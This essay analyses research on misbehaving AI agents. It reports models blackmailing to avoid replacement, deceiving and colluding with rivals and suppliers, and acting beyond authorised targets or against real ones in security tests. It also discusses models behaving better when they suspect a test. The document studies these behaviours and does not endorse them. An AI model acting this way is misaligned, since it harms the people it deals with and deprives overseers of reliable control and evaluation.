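In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. They varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the objective in the prompt and whether the company was about to replace the model. With neither a conflict nor a threat of replacement, the models almost never blackmailed anyone or leaked secrets. Either one alone led some of them to do so.

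A few models resorted to blackmail even when the company's emails described the replacement as sharing their objective. An agent that cared only about that objective would have had little reason to resist being replaced, just as a paperclip maximiser should not mind if another system makes the paperclips. These models may have valued their own survival, doubted the description, or written what they would expect a threatened AI in a story to do.

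Li and colleagues looked for similar influences in the vending arena, where agents had no instructions for or against deceiving or colluding with rivals. The odds that an agent's next email to a rival would be misaligned were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails from that rival had been misaligned. At the average rate, that would be a rise in probability from about 13 to 19 per cent. Running low on stock raised the odds by a similar amount, but this result was weaker when other language models judged the emails. Falling revenue made no detectable difference.

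Misaligned emails also became rarer as the year went on. Simple game theory suggests they should become more common, since an agent has less to fear from retaliation as a known end approaches. The agents may have probed their rivals early and then settled into a routine, but Li and colleagues couldn't separate this from other explanations. They also don't claim that any of these influences is a cause.

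A model that behaves well in one test may behave badly in another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a test by OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's safety report on Astra also describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source software maintainers and created fake identities.

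Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out these findings, which undercut its portrayal of Astra as a far better-behaved model. Astra stayed within its limits in OpenAI's test, but that did not guarantee it would do so elsewhere.

### People the task didn't mention

In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026, agents with internet access for a security exercise took unsanctioned actions against real targets. Some of those actions involved deceiving people whose approval the agents needed. According to IT Brief UK, AISI explained that the agent had persistently pursued its assigned objective and explored routes outside its operators' plans.

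Such an objective, like the order to fetch coffee, gives an agent a reason to deal with whoever stands in its way, but no information about them. A language model can draw on what it learned about people from human writing, which contains many examples of them persuading and deceiving one another.

The objective can't explain all of the behaviour, because the models differed here as well. The software developer Simon Willison notes that most of the incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and only a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. He found the behaviour unsurprising because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and disabled the developers' safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. The incident counts are hard to compare without knowing how many opportunities each model had.

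In the vending arena, the models treated rivals as possible partners, customers and threats, although each model's score depended only on its own bank balance. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 offered rivals wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and the third competitor, Kimi K3, broke one.

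### Stated goals and actual goals

These comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that an objective written in a prompt fixes an agent's strategy. They don't refute the conditional claim, which concerns the goals an agent actually has. A model's earlier training may leave it with concerns of its own about honesty, other people or itself, so two models with the same prompt may have different goals. They may also differ in their beliefs, rules and abilities.

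Suppose one model joins a price cartel and another refuses. Several explanations fit, and further experiments could help to distinguish them.

| Why the second model might refuse | An experiment that would help to check |
|---|---|
| It cares about customers as well as money | Raise the profit from joining and see whether it eventually accepts |
| It has a strict rule against collusion | Raise the profit and see whether it still refuses |
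| It expects its partners to cheat | Make the agreement enforceable |
| It expects someone to punish it | Give it good evidence that nobody will |
| It hasn't worked out that joining would pay | Show it the calculation |

Opus 5.5 considered collusion before rejecting it, so it hadn't overlooked the possibility. Andon Labs also found that it lied to suppliers, so a general concern for honesty doesn't explain its refusals. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. A more complicated goal, such as making money without fixing prices, would fit both the refusals and the lies. But, as with the honest courier, that description is useful only if it also predicts what the model will do in new cases.

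Prompt wording creates a further difficulty. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which also pits models against classic strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, reports that the instructions heavily influence how a model plays. If a model maximised its points and understood the rules equally well each time, describing the game differently while keeping the payoffs at 5, 3, 1 and 0 shouldn't change its play. When it does, the description may have changed what the model is trying to do, or the model may not have been maximising points in the first place.

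Some of what looks like strategy may also be error. About 65 per cent of the emails that Li and colleagues flagged made false factual claims, and 137 of those claims concerned payments. The agent could have checked all of these payment claims against its bank records, and in 73 per cent of cases it had read those records within the previous simulated day. The summaries of reasoning available to Li and colleagues showed an explicit intention to mislead, collude or do something similar for only 15 per cent of flagged emails, and most of those concerned collusion. The summaries may leave out some intentions, but a model that loses track of its own payments would produce many of the same emails.

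Confusion doesn't explain everything either. Agents kept 57 per cent of the promises of money or goods that they made in flagged emails, compared with 32 per cent of those in neutral emails, so they often acted on what they wrote in the flagged ones. Andon Labs also uses a stricter standard for lies, counting a false statement only if the true figure was in the text in front of the model or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5's price list clearly meets that standard.

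### Imitating people

Language models first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people, so an agent might bluff or bargain because a person in that situation would. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models they tested couldn't have relied on memory, because random opponents, varied match lengths and other language models made the tournaments unlike anything in the published research. The models' written reasons often mention how long the match might last and what kind of opponent the model faces, and Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning shaped the decisions.

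That is a good argument against the idea that the models just recited tit-for-tat from a textbook, but it is less effective against a broader kind of imitation. A model could have learned from thousands of examples how a ruthless player thinks, and then reasoned the same way in a game it had never seen. It would react to its opponent and to the length of the match, and might look just like an agent that wanted points.

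Fauchard and colleagues observed that language-model agents playing Werewolf with the objective of making their own team lose still tended to protect themselves, even though their deaths would usually have helped. Staying alive can be useful to a saboteur, who can then go on causing trouble. But people who play Werewolf also generally try not to die, so the models may have been following the usual way of playing instead of working out what their unusual objective required.

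A model's behaviour can be both imitative and goal-directed. If a model reliably imitates someone who wants money, even in new situations, we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent that wants money. The difference between imitating that person and having the goal matters when the situation stops resembling the model's training text, or when a detail of the prompt suggests a different character. The model's apparent goal might then change even though the payoffs are the same.

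### Knowing that it's a test

Agents in these experiments may also recognise that nothing is at stake. Inc. Russia reports that the vending models recognised they were in a simulation, and Andon Labs' researchers regard the runs as a source of individual observations, not a sound basis for ranking models by reliability.

An agent's beliefs about whether it is being tested can change its behaviour while its goals stay the same. Suppose an agent gains 3 by lying to a supplier but counts a lie to a real person as a loss of 10. It lies if it thinks the chance that the supplier is real is below 30 per cent. A model that puts the chance at 10 per cent will therefore lie and one that puts it at 90 per cent won't, though both care equally about real people. An observer who assumed that both models believed the supplier was real would wrongly conclude that only the second cared about not lying to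 real people.

Suspicion can also have the opposite effect, if an agent thinks the testers are judging its conduct. In the Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the beliefs may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, a low rate of misconduct in an obvious test is weak evidence that a model would behave well elsewhere.

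Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the vending results. He argues that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that today's models do. A model willing to cheat only simulated suppliers would be unsafe to put in charge of a real business unless it could reliably tell them from real ones.
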